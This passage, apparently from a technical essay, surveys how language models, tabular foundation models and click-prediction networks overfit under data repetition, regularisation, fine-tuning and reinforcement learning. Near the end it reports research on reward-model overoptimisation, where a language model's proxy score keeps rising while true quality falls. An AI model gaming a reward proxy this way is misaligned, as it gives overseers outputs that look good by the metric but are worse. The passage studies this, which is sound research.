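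In the corpus-poor case, ten passes add 0.21 bits per byte to the loss. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.6 nats per token, which is large. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, about 100 million tokens remain after filtering in one web collection for each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. The last row would mean an extra 2 nats per token. It comes from models less than half as large, all trained without weight decay or dropout, so it is better treated as a warning about repetition than as a forecast of the loss.

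GPT-3 lies between these cases. About a third of its training tokens came from sources that were used nearly three times on average and together contained 34 billion unique tokens. In models with 45 million weights, Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the text raised the loss by about a quarter as much as the formula implies. Applying that fraction to GPT-3 gives an excess loss of about 0.05 nats per token, or 3% of its estimated loss. This is a very long extrapolation, but it is consistent with the small amount of overfitting that Brown and colleagues accepted.

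The formula also explains why studies disagreed about model size. Larger models overfit sooner only when their corpus does not grow with them. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for the model with 127 million weights to about 4 for the one with 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per weight, the best number of passes on web text stayed at about four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights.

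With a fixed corpus, increasing model size eventually stopped helping. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model with 164 million weights trained for 5.3 passes over the text. Within the range they studied, any further computation makes the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues got better results outside that range, with much larger models and fewer passes.

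The order of repetition also matters. When models read each portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving on, their held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they read the whole corpus before repeating any of it. Yet the models that repeated each portion in a row had almost the same loss on new text as on their training text. A small gap between these two losses can therefore come with poor predictions even in real language models, as it did for the imaginary lookup table.

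The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. A model with 59 million weights trained on computer code got steadily worse after its best number of passes, and after 16 passes its loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest. The same model trained on books had not got worse after 16 passes. Code is more repetitive than books, and across seven kinds of text, heavy repetition did more harm when the text was more predictable.

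### How far regularisation can replace text

Supporters of the learner view can object that these models overfit because developers trained them with settings meant for fresh text. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep reinforcing it. This favors patterns that thousands of passages share over quirks of a single passage.

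Weight decay is usually set to 0.1. In the experiments with 200 million tokens, the best settings were 1.6 for the 300-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the 600-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models. With these settings, held-out loss fell steadily as models grew, even at 140 times the size that the Chinchilla ratio gives for 200 million tokens. This agrees with a theory of over-parametrised regression, which predicts that the double descent peak disappears when regularisation is well tuned.

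Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. These are their results for 250 million unique tokens, with the model size and number of passes that their formula recommended:

| Computing budget (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10¹⁸ | 350 million weights, 6 passes: perplexity 23.38 | 350 million weights, 6 passes: perplexity 22.93 |
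| 5×10¹⁸ | 700 million weights, 5 passes: perplexity 22.91 | 550 million weights, 6 passes: perplexity 21.66 |
| 1×10¹⁹ | 3 billion weights, 2 passes: perplexity 23.13 | 1 billion weights, 6 passes: perplexity 20.34 |

With the usual weight decay, tripling the computing budget barely lowered the loss, but with strong weight decay the loss kept falling. When models read the text only once, however, strong weight decay made them worse at every budget. Dropout also made models worse in the single-pass experiments of Komatsuzaki and of Liu, Bauer and Manning. Methods that reduce overfitting can harm a model when there is little overfitting to reduce.

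Averaging the predictions of several models helps even more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested ensembles of up to eight copies of a model, each trained with a different random seed. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model. Large ensembles did best when their members trained for more passes with less weight decay, so each one overfitted more. Different models pick up different chance patterns in the text, and averaging cancels many of them, as it did in Cheng and Spiegel's image experiments. A single model can also learn from an ensemble's output. One with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

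A third approach changes the text a little on each pass. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, had models predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. This lowered held-out loss even when the models already used strong weight decay. The reduction grew from 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model to 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It came mostly from hard contexts such as rare names, mixed alphabets and messy web text, where a model might otherwise rely on irrelevant details.

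In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of changes when training a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Without any changes, held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015, after 16 passes through the data, then rose for the rest of the run. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss to 3.841. The best combination lowered it to 3.805 by replacing fewer tokens, reversing some of the text, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one. The experiments used very light weight decay, so some of this gain might disappear in a better-regularised model.

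Diffusion language models take the idea furthest by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicting them from the tokens on both sides. A passage of L tokens provides only L contexts for next-token prediction, but there are 2^L ways to choose which tokens to hide, so a diffusion model rarely gets the same prediction task twice.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, ordinary models did best at about 50 passes and diffusion models at 500, the most tested. When the researchers fitted the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to diffusion models, the constant rose from 15 to about 500. By that formula, 100 passes over the same text are equivalent to about 91 passes over new text for a diffusion model and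 16 for an ordinary one. When text is used only once, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computing to match an ordinary model.

Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models eventually overfit, but much later than ordinary models. In their largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code and overtook an ordinary model trained with matching settings.

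Much of this advantage disappears once the ordinary models have proper regularisation. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Averaged over six benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with stronger weight decay scored 50.0%, and one with 10% dropout in part of the network scored 51.3%. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison using held-out loss. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters beat an ordinary one by 3.60 to 3.88. With strong weight decay in both, the ordinary model had 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about equal.)

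This table gives each method's value as a multiple of unique data. A value of 2 means the comparison model would need twice as much text to do as well.

| Method | Compared with | Worth in unique data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, tuned weight decay, 1.4 billion weights | Ordinary training | 2.09× | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| The same, extrapolated to unlimited size | Ordinary training | 2.29× | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
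| Five such models averaged | Ordinary training | 3.75× | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| The same, extrapolated to unlimited size and number | Ordinary training | 5.17× | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| Hidden tokens added to strong weight decay | Strong weight decay alone | About 1.3× (extrapolated to unlimited size) | Xu and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Ordinary model with the usual weight decay | At least 3× | Ni and colleagues |
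| Diffusion model | Ordinary model with strong weight decay | About 1× | Xu and colleagues (from similar losses) |

Chen and colleagues do not convert their gain into an amount of text.

These results partly support the learner view, because with the right training, larger networks kept improving on a corpus they could have memorised. But they needed regularisation, since they overfitted badly with the usual settings. The gains were also limited. Researchers estimated that the lowest possible loss with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing was 3.17, compared with about 1.9 with unlimited text. Regularisation made a small corpus as useful as one up to five times its size, but no method made 200 million tokens nearly as useful as trillions.

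### When loss and ability disagree

Some models got better at tasks while their held-out loss was getting worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model's held-out loss began to rise after about 28 passes, but its benchmark scores only began to fall after about 84. Ni and colleagues also found that a rising held-out loss did not necessarily mean worse benchmark scores, which they attribute to overconfidence.

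A confident mistake raises the loss sharply, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. Suppose that on one token in a hundred, a model lowers the probability of the right token from 0.05 to 0.0005. Its average loss rises by 0.046 nats, even though its first choice on those tokens was wrong both before and after.

In the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, the damage to copying did not show up in the average loss, but the benchmark results show that average loss can also exaggerate damage. The best number of passes may therefore be higher than a developer would choose from held-out loss alone. These studies used small models, so it is unclear whether the same holds for large ones.

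### How much text is left

Repetition matters more every year because computing grows much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that each year web text grows by 3%, while the computing that developers use for pretraining quadruples.

The most quoted estimate, from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2024), is that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach, contains 3,100 trillion.

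Much of the text on the indexed web is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of it without much loss in performance, and that repeated passes over the same text help as much as one pass over three to five times as much text. Keeping 20% of the indexed web leaves about 100 trillion tokens, and counting each three times gives about 300 trillion. That is their central estimate of the effective stock, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

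The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The estimate is now more than two years old, but 姚 (2026) still relied on it in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an October article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The trend would give about 58 trillion tokens for 2026, but developers who publish their figures have fallen behind it. Soofi S, for example, was trained on about 20 trillion in its longest phase of training. Other developers may have used more.

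Chai and Xiong's formula suggests that running out of new general text would not hurt models at first. By their formula, a model with a trillion weights that read 100 trillion unique tokens four times would have an excess loss of about 0.0005 bits per byte. This extrapolates from models less than a thousandth of the size. If it is roughly right, the shortage will be worst for particular languages and subjects.

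Chinese is one example. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. If that share also holds for tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, less than half as many as Kimi K2 trained on.

Better text can partly make up for a lack of new text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Switching to the newest corpus helped as much as using 12 times the computing, while switching to the newest recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the computing. Their tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

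Text from other domains also helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that used only ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images on the web are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens, and videos to another 1,350 trillion.

### Does rewritten text count as new?

Developers can also have a model write more text. Whether this adds anything depends on what that model has already read.

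The cleanest test of training on generated text uses a generator that has read only the original text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text, then had it generate text without a prompt. It trained a second model of the same size and design from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text. The second model did much better than the best model of that size trained on the real text alone, and about as well as the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model.

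The generated text cannot contain information about the outside world that was not in the 200 million tokens, but it still helped. The researchers suggest that the second model in effect averages its own view of the text with the first model's, as an ensemble would. In this case, synthetic text works as regularisation. Mixing in the real text was crucial, because other researchers have found that models can get worse when they train on earlier models' output. 姚 describes the same risk for the web as a whole, where errors in AI-written pages could build up from one generation of models to the next.

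Rewriting existing documents is a more common method. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 study by another group rephrased web documents and found that adding more of the rephrased versions lowered held-out loss on real web text. If the rewriting model was trained on trillions of other tokens, its versions can also add knowledge from that text, which makes them more useful than exact repeats. But they are probably less useful than new pages, since Kazdan and colleagues found that AI-written text starts to repeat itself in meaning sooner than ordinary web text.

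Even just splitting the same words into different tokens can help a model that trains on the same text many times. Chai and Xiong split the text differently on each pass. This lowered held-out loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes, but raised it slightly with four passes or fewer. Like weight decay and dropout, the method helped only when the model was overfitting.

Rewriting has a firmer limit for facts, because it can't add any that the corpus lacks. If a corpus mentions a village doctor's birthday once, ten rephrased versions of the page may help a model remember it, but they won't help the model learn another doctor's birthday that the corpus never mentions.

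## Does the argument hold for small tables, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

If language models avoid overfitting because they train on fresh text, large networks should do badly when examples are few. Small tables are an obvious test. The same shortage arises after pretraining, when developers train language models further on sets that may hold only a few hundred examples.

### What a small table lacks

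In the table of 1,000 patients, each row has one yes-or-no label, such as whether the patient recovered, so the labels contain at most 1,000 bits. A 500-token page of text contains more, about 1,150 bits at the 2.3 bits per token estimated for GPT-3. A network with a million weights could store about 3.6 million bits, or 3,600 times what the labels contain.

The labels are also noisy, since two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. Adding rows is slow, because a hospital that wants another 1,000 has to treat another 1,000 patients and wait for their outcomes, whereas a developer can add a million web pages to a corpus overnight.

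A network could instead learn to predict every cell of the table from the others, much as a language model predicts every token. That would give 50,000 examples, but they would still come from 1,000 patients. Other tables would also help less than extra web pages help a language model. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a word keeps its meaning from one document to the next, while the same value can mean different things in different tables. For example, 140 might be a blood pressure in one table and a price in another. They add that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

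### Trees against neural networks

For about 20 years, gradient-boosted decision trees were the strongest methods for tables. A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 60. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. Each method was tried with about 400 random settings on each dataset. The tree-based models did better at every tuning budget.

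Overfitting was only part of the reason. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed out the irregular patterns in the training labels, the trees became much less accurate while the networks hardly changed. The trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks were missing. So the networks' preference for simple functions, which the learner view relies on, was partly a handicap on tables. Columns with no useful information also hurt ordinary networks more than trees, a problem closer to overfitting. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) adds that trees cope better with missing values, noise and mixtures of numbers and categories.

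The 2022 benchmark left out tables with fewer than 3,000 rows, so it did not test anything as small as the table of patients.

### A network trained on 130 million invented tables

Hollmann and colleagues found a way to give a network plenty of data without collecting a single extra patient. Their model, TabPFN, learns from invented tables and then makes predictions on real ones. The procedure has six steps:

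1. A program randomly chooses the general properties of a table, such as its numbers of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a diagram in which some variables influence others. Each link is a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, with some noise added.
3. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the graph. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the label, distorts some columns and deletes some values.
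4. It hides the labels of 128 rows. The network reads the table, including the remaining labels, and predicts the hidden ones. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable, using the same kind of loss as in language models.
5. After about 130 million tables, training stops and the weights stay fixed.
6. A user gives the network a real table with some labels missing, and the network fills them in after reading the table once.

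The last step resembles a language model learning a task from examples in its prompt. The network's weights don't change, so it cannot store the patients' outcomes in them.

The sample is large because there are many tasks, each a separate table, rather than many rows in one table. The network trains on 130 million tables with 128 hidden labels in each, which gives about 17 billion answers, or about 2,400 for each of the classification model's 7 million weights. Each table is also new, so Aitchison's argument for fresh data applies, with a whole table in place of a passage of text. On average, each training step lowers the loss on new tables from the same generator.

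Reading a table can still lead a model astray if it takes an accident for a pattern, but the training discourages that. Suppose the invented tables have ten labelled rows and one yes-or-no column. In half of the tables, the column matches the label 90% of the time, and in the other half the two are unrelated. The best possible predictions are:

| Matches in the ten labelled rows | Chance that the column is informative | Probability that the next label matches |
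|---|---|---|
| 9 | 97.5% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.52 |
| 1 | Almost 0% | 0.50 |

With six matches out of ten, copying the observed frequency would give 0.6. A network that has learned from many such tables should predict 0.52, because a result like this is usually due to chance. Hollmann and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to Bayesian prediction in which the generator supplies the prior (the assumptions held before seeing the data).

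The tests of TabPFN used real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, although its training tables had at most 2,048 labelled rows. On 29 classification datasets, it took 2.8 seconds on average and beat all the other methods, even when those had four hours for tuning. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings. CatBoost, the strongest tree method, scored 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. With half the rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did with all of them.

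Later models are much larger. *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with 409 million weights, also trained only on invented tables. The model ranked first among untuned models on TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets, and beat systems that tune and combine many models for hours. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) lists a TabArena table from a blood transfusion centre with only 748 rows, so TabFM has more than 500,000 weights for each row. Fitting that many weights to so few rows would risk severe overfitting, but TabFM's weights were not fitted to them.

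The tasks can even come from a single table. *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table* (2025) counts each choice of a label column and a set of input columns as a separate task, so a table with 10 columns gives 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120, tasks. When the number of tasks rose from five to tens of thousands, performance on other datasets went from barely better than guessing to good. These tasks share the same rows and are far from independent, so their number overstates how much data there is. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that models trained with longer contexts, and so larger tasks, did better on TabArena.

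### Limits of the invented tables

In the example with ten rows, one match out of ten should suggest that the column predicts the opposite of the label. The network would still output 0.50, because its training tables contained no such pattern. Training it on more tables from the same generator would not correct this.

Real models have had gaps of this kind. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that makes the model, the earlier TabPFN-2.5 struggled with patterns that oscillate rapidly. The company improved the oscillating functions in its generator, and the new model handled such patterns well. It also added tables with spatial structure, changes over time and test rows unlike the training rows. TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, which are pieces of invented tables.

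The size limits have risen quickly:

| Model | Year | Weights (classification) | Largest tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 26 million | 1,000 rows, 100 columns |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 7 million | 10,000 rows, 500 columns |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 11 million | 50,000 rows, 2,000 columns |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 53 million | 1 million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 |
| TabFM | 2026 | 409 million | 16,384 rows, 100 columns (in training) |

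These limits are soft. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives 50,000 rows for that model, while the TabPFN-3 report credits it with 100,000.

*Beyond IID* (2026) gives the broadest comparison, covering 142 real datasets, each with 100 to 1 million training rows. Pretrained tabular models were significantly better than tuned trees and tuned neural networks on half of the datasets, at least as good on another 20%, and clearly worse on 42 datasets. Only two properties reliably predicted a poor result for the pretrained models. One was having more than 100,000 training rows. The other was grouped data, where the model has to predict for groups that are missing from its training rows, such as a new hospital. A thousand patients from five hospitals are only five examples of hospitals, so a grouped table, like a long novel by one author, contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests.

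The evidence on large tables conflicts. Prior Labs reports that, on 13 datasets with 100,000 to 1 million rows, TabPFN-3 beat tree models tuned for eight hours. *Beyond IID* found that TabPFN-3 fell far behind tree models on 22 datasets of that size. Several *Beyond IID* researchers work at Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to favor that result. The two tests used different datasets, and Prior Labs included only those with at most 200 columns.

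Tabular foundation models do not always outperform established methods, even on smaller tables. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no such advantage, which is a reason for caution about the table of patients.

### Ten million rows and a single pass

A large table does not always protect a network from overfitting either. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, trained a network to predict whether users would click on an advertisement. They used 10 million rows from the Chinese company Alibaba and tested the network on rows from the next day. Test performance improved throughout the first pass over the data, then dropped abruptly at the start of the second. The same thing happened on two public datasets.

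The rows consist mostly of ID numbers, such as those of the advertised item and the items the user clicked on before. The network has an embedding table with eight weights for each ID. There are 22 million different IDs, so the table contains about 177 million weights, while the layers that turn the embeddings into a prediction have fewer than 30,000.

The drop remained when the researchers changed the size of the embeddings or of the other layers, so the number of weights was not the cause. Logistic regression, a simple method with one weight per ID, overfitted only slightly, but a network with one number per ID still showed the drop. Weight decay and dropout did not help, although they had helped in the experiments with repeated text.

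Zhang and colleagues explain the drop through the embeddings of rare IDs. Suppose an item appears once in the log and the user clicks on it. On the first pass, the item's embedding contains no information about that click until training shifts it slightly towards "clicked". On the second pass, the embedding already contains some information about the click. The upper layers quickly learn to rely on this kind of information, which is missing for new rows.

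Several checks support this account. At the start of the second pass, the embeddings of clicked and unclicked training rows suddenly became easier to tell apart, while those of test rows did not. The weights of the upper layers also began to change much faster. The drop shrank when the researchers froze the upper layers after the first pass, and it appeared when they trained only those layers. Leaving out the item IDs removed the drop but gave a worse model than a single pass with all the IDs.

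Rare IDs probably explain why a second pass harms these models much more than it harms language models. An ID appeared 50 times in the log on average, but the less common half of IDs appeared only about 2.5 times each. A token in GPT-3's vocabulary appeared about 6 million times on average in 300 billion training tokens, so its embedding can store very little about any single passage.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

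Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of what it should do. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used long worked solutions to problems, each up to 10,000 tokens. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how many different solutions those steps covered. This table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

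| Passes | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B on 400 solutions repeated 128 times worked far better than training it on 51,200 solutions used once. By 32 passes, the model's top prediction matched every token of the training solutions. Its loss on other solutions of the same kind had risen substantially, yet it solved more new problems.

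The formula that Chai and Xiong fitted to models trained from scratch would predict severe overfitting here, since the model has at least 1,750 weights for each unique token and goes over the text 128 times. Kopiczko and colleagues did not establish why repetition helps, but they suggest that it brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Some of the gain came from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers before running out of space after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics from them.

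Both Qwen models scored best at about the point where they had nearly memorised the training solutions, then got worse with further repetition. Qwen3-4B lost most of what it had gained.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, overfitted models on purpose. They trained each model for 20 passes on 2,000 short pieces of fiction, about half a million tokens, which brought the training loss close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the openings of other texts rose from 36 to 389. The models then continued those texts by always choosing the most probable token, a method that often makes ordinary models repeat themselves. Human judges preferred the continuations by the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to the original text, or rated them equally good, 34.3% of the time, up from 4.9% before overfitting.

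Fewer than 2% of the continuations contained more than 10 consecutive tokens from the training set, so they were rarely copies. One overfitted model gave "United" a probability of 92.8% after "Manchester", although neither word occurs in that set, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. Much of the benefit came from avoiding repetition. Choosing at random among likely tokens also kept Llama 3.1 8B from repeating itself. This worked about as well as overfitting on shorter texts (50.5% against 50.1%) but less well on longer ones (38.5% against 42.9%).

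A rough calculation shows why a pretrained model can manage with so few examples. Suppose that pretraining has left a model with 1,000 plausible ways to answer, and fine-tuning only has to choose one. By the same kind of bound that Wilson uses, with 400 independent examples and 95% confidence, the held-out error of the chosen way is at most

√[ (ln 1,000 + ln 20) / (2 × 400) ] = 0.11

above its training error. A bound that allowed any setting of 7 billion weights would be worthless. Real fine-tuning does not choose from a fixed list, but a small learning rate keeps the weights near their starting point, and most of what the model learned from trillions of tokens survives. TabPFN benefits in a similar way, because its pretraining has already ruled out most of the patterns that ten or a thousand rows might suggest by accident.

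### Reinforcement learning on very few problems

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this with a single mathematics problem. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on about 1,200 problems. Its test score kept rising after it could reliably solve the training problem.

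In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so the training text keeps changing even when the problem does not. But much of the improvement seems to come from abilities the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model of the same family with random rewards, and its accuracy on the same test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Models from other families often gained nothing from such rewards.

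Pretraining gives much less protection against overfitting when the language model's answers are graded by another model fitted to limited data. Developers often train a reward model on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then train the language model to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. As optimisation against a smaller model went on, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

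When the language model simply wrote several answers and submitted the one that the imitation rated highest, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the submitted answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1 (invented values), the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

This is overfitting to the reward model's training sample. Fresh answers do not prevent it, because they give unbiased gradients for the reward model's score, which has the same errors in every batch. Training therefore pushes the language model towards the answers that the reward model overrates most. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

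Training can also narrow a model to its training tasks even when the grading is correct, as happened to the coding models tuned to one benchmark. Kopiczko and colleagues looked for a similar loss in Olmo3-7B and found that fine-tuning lowered its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. The score fell less when they repeated 200 solutions than when they trained for the same number of steps on fresh ones.
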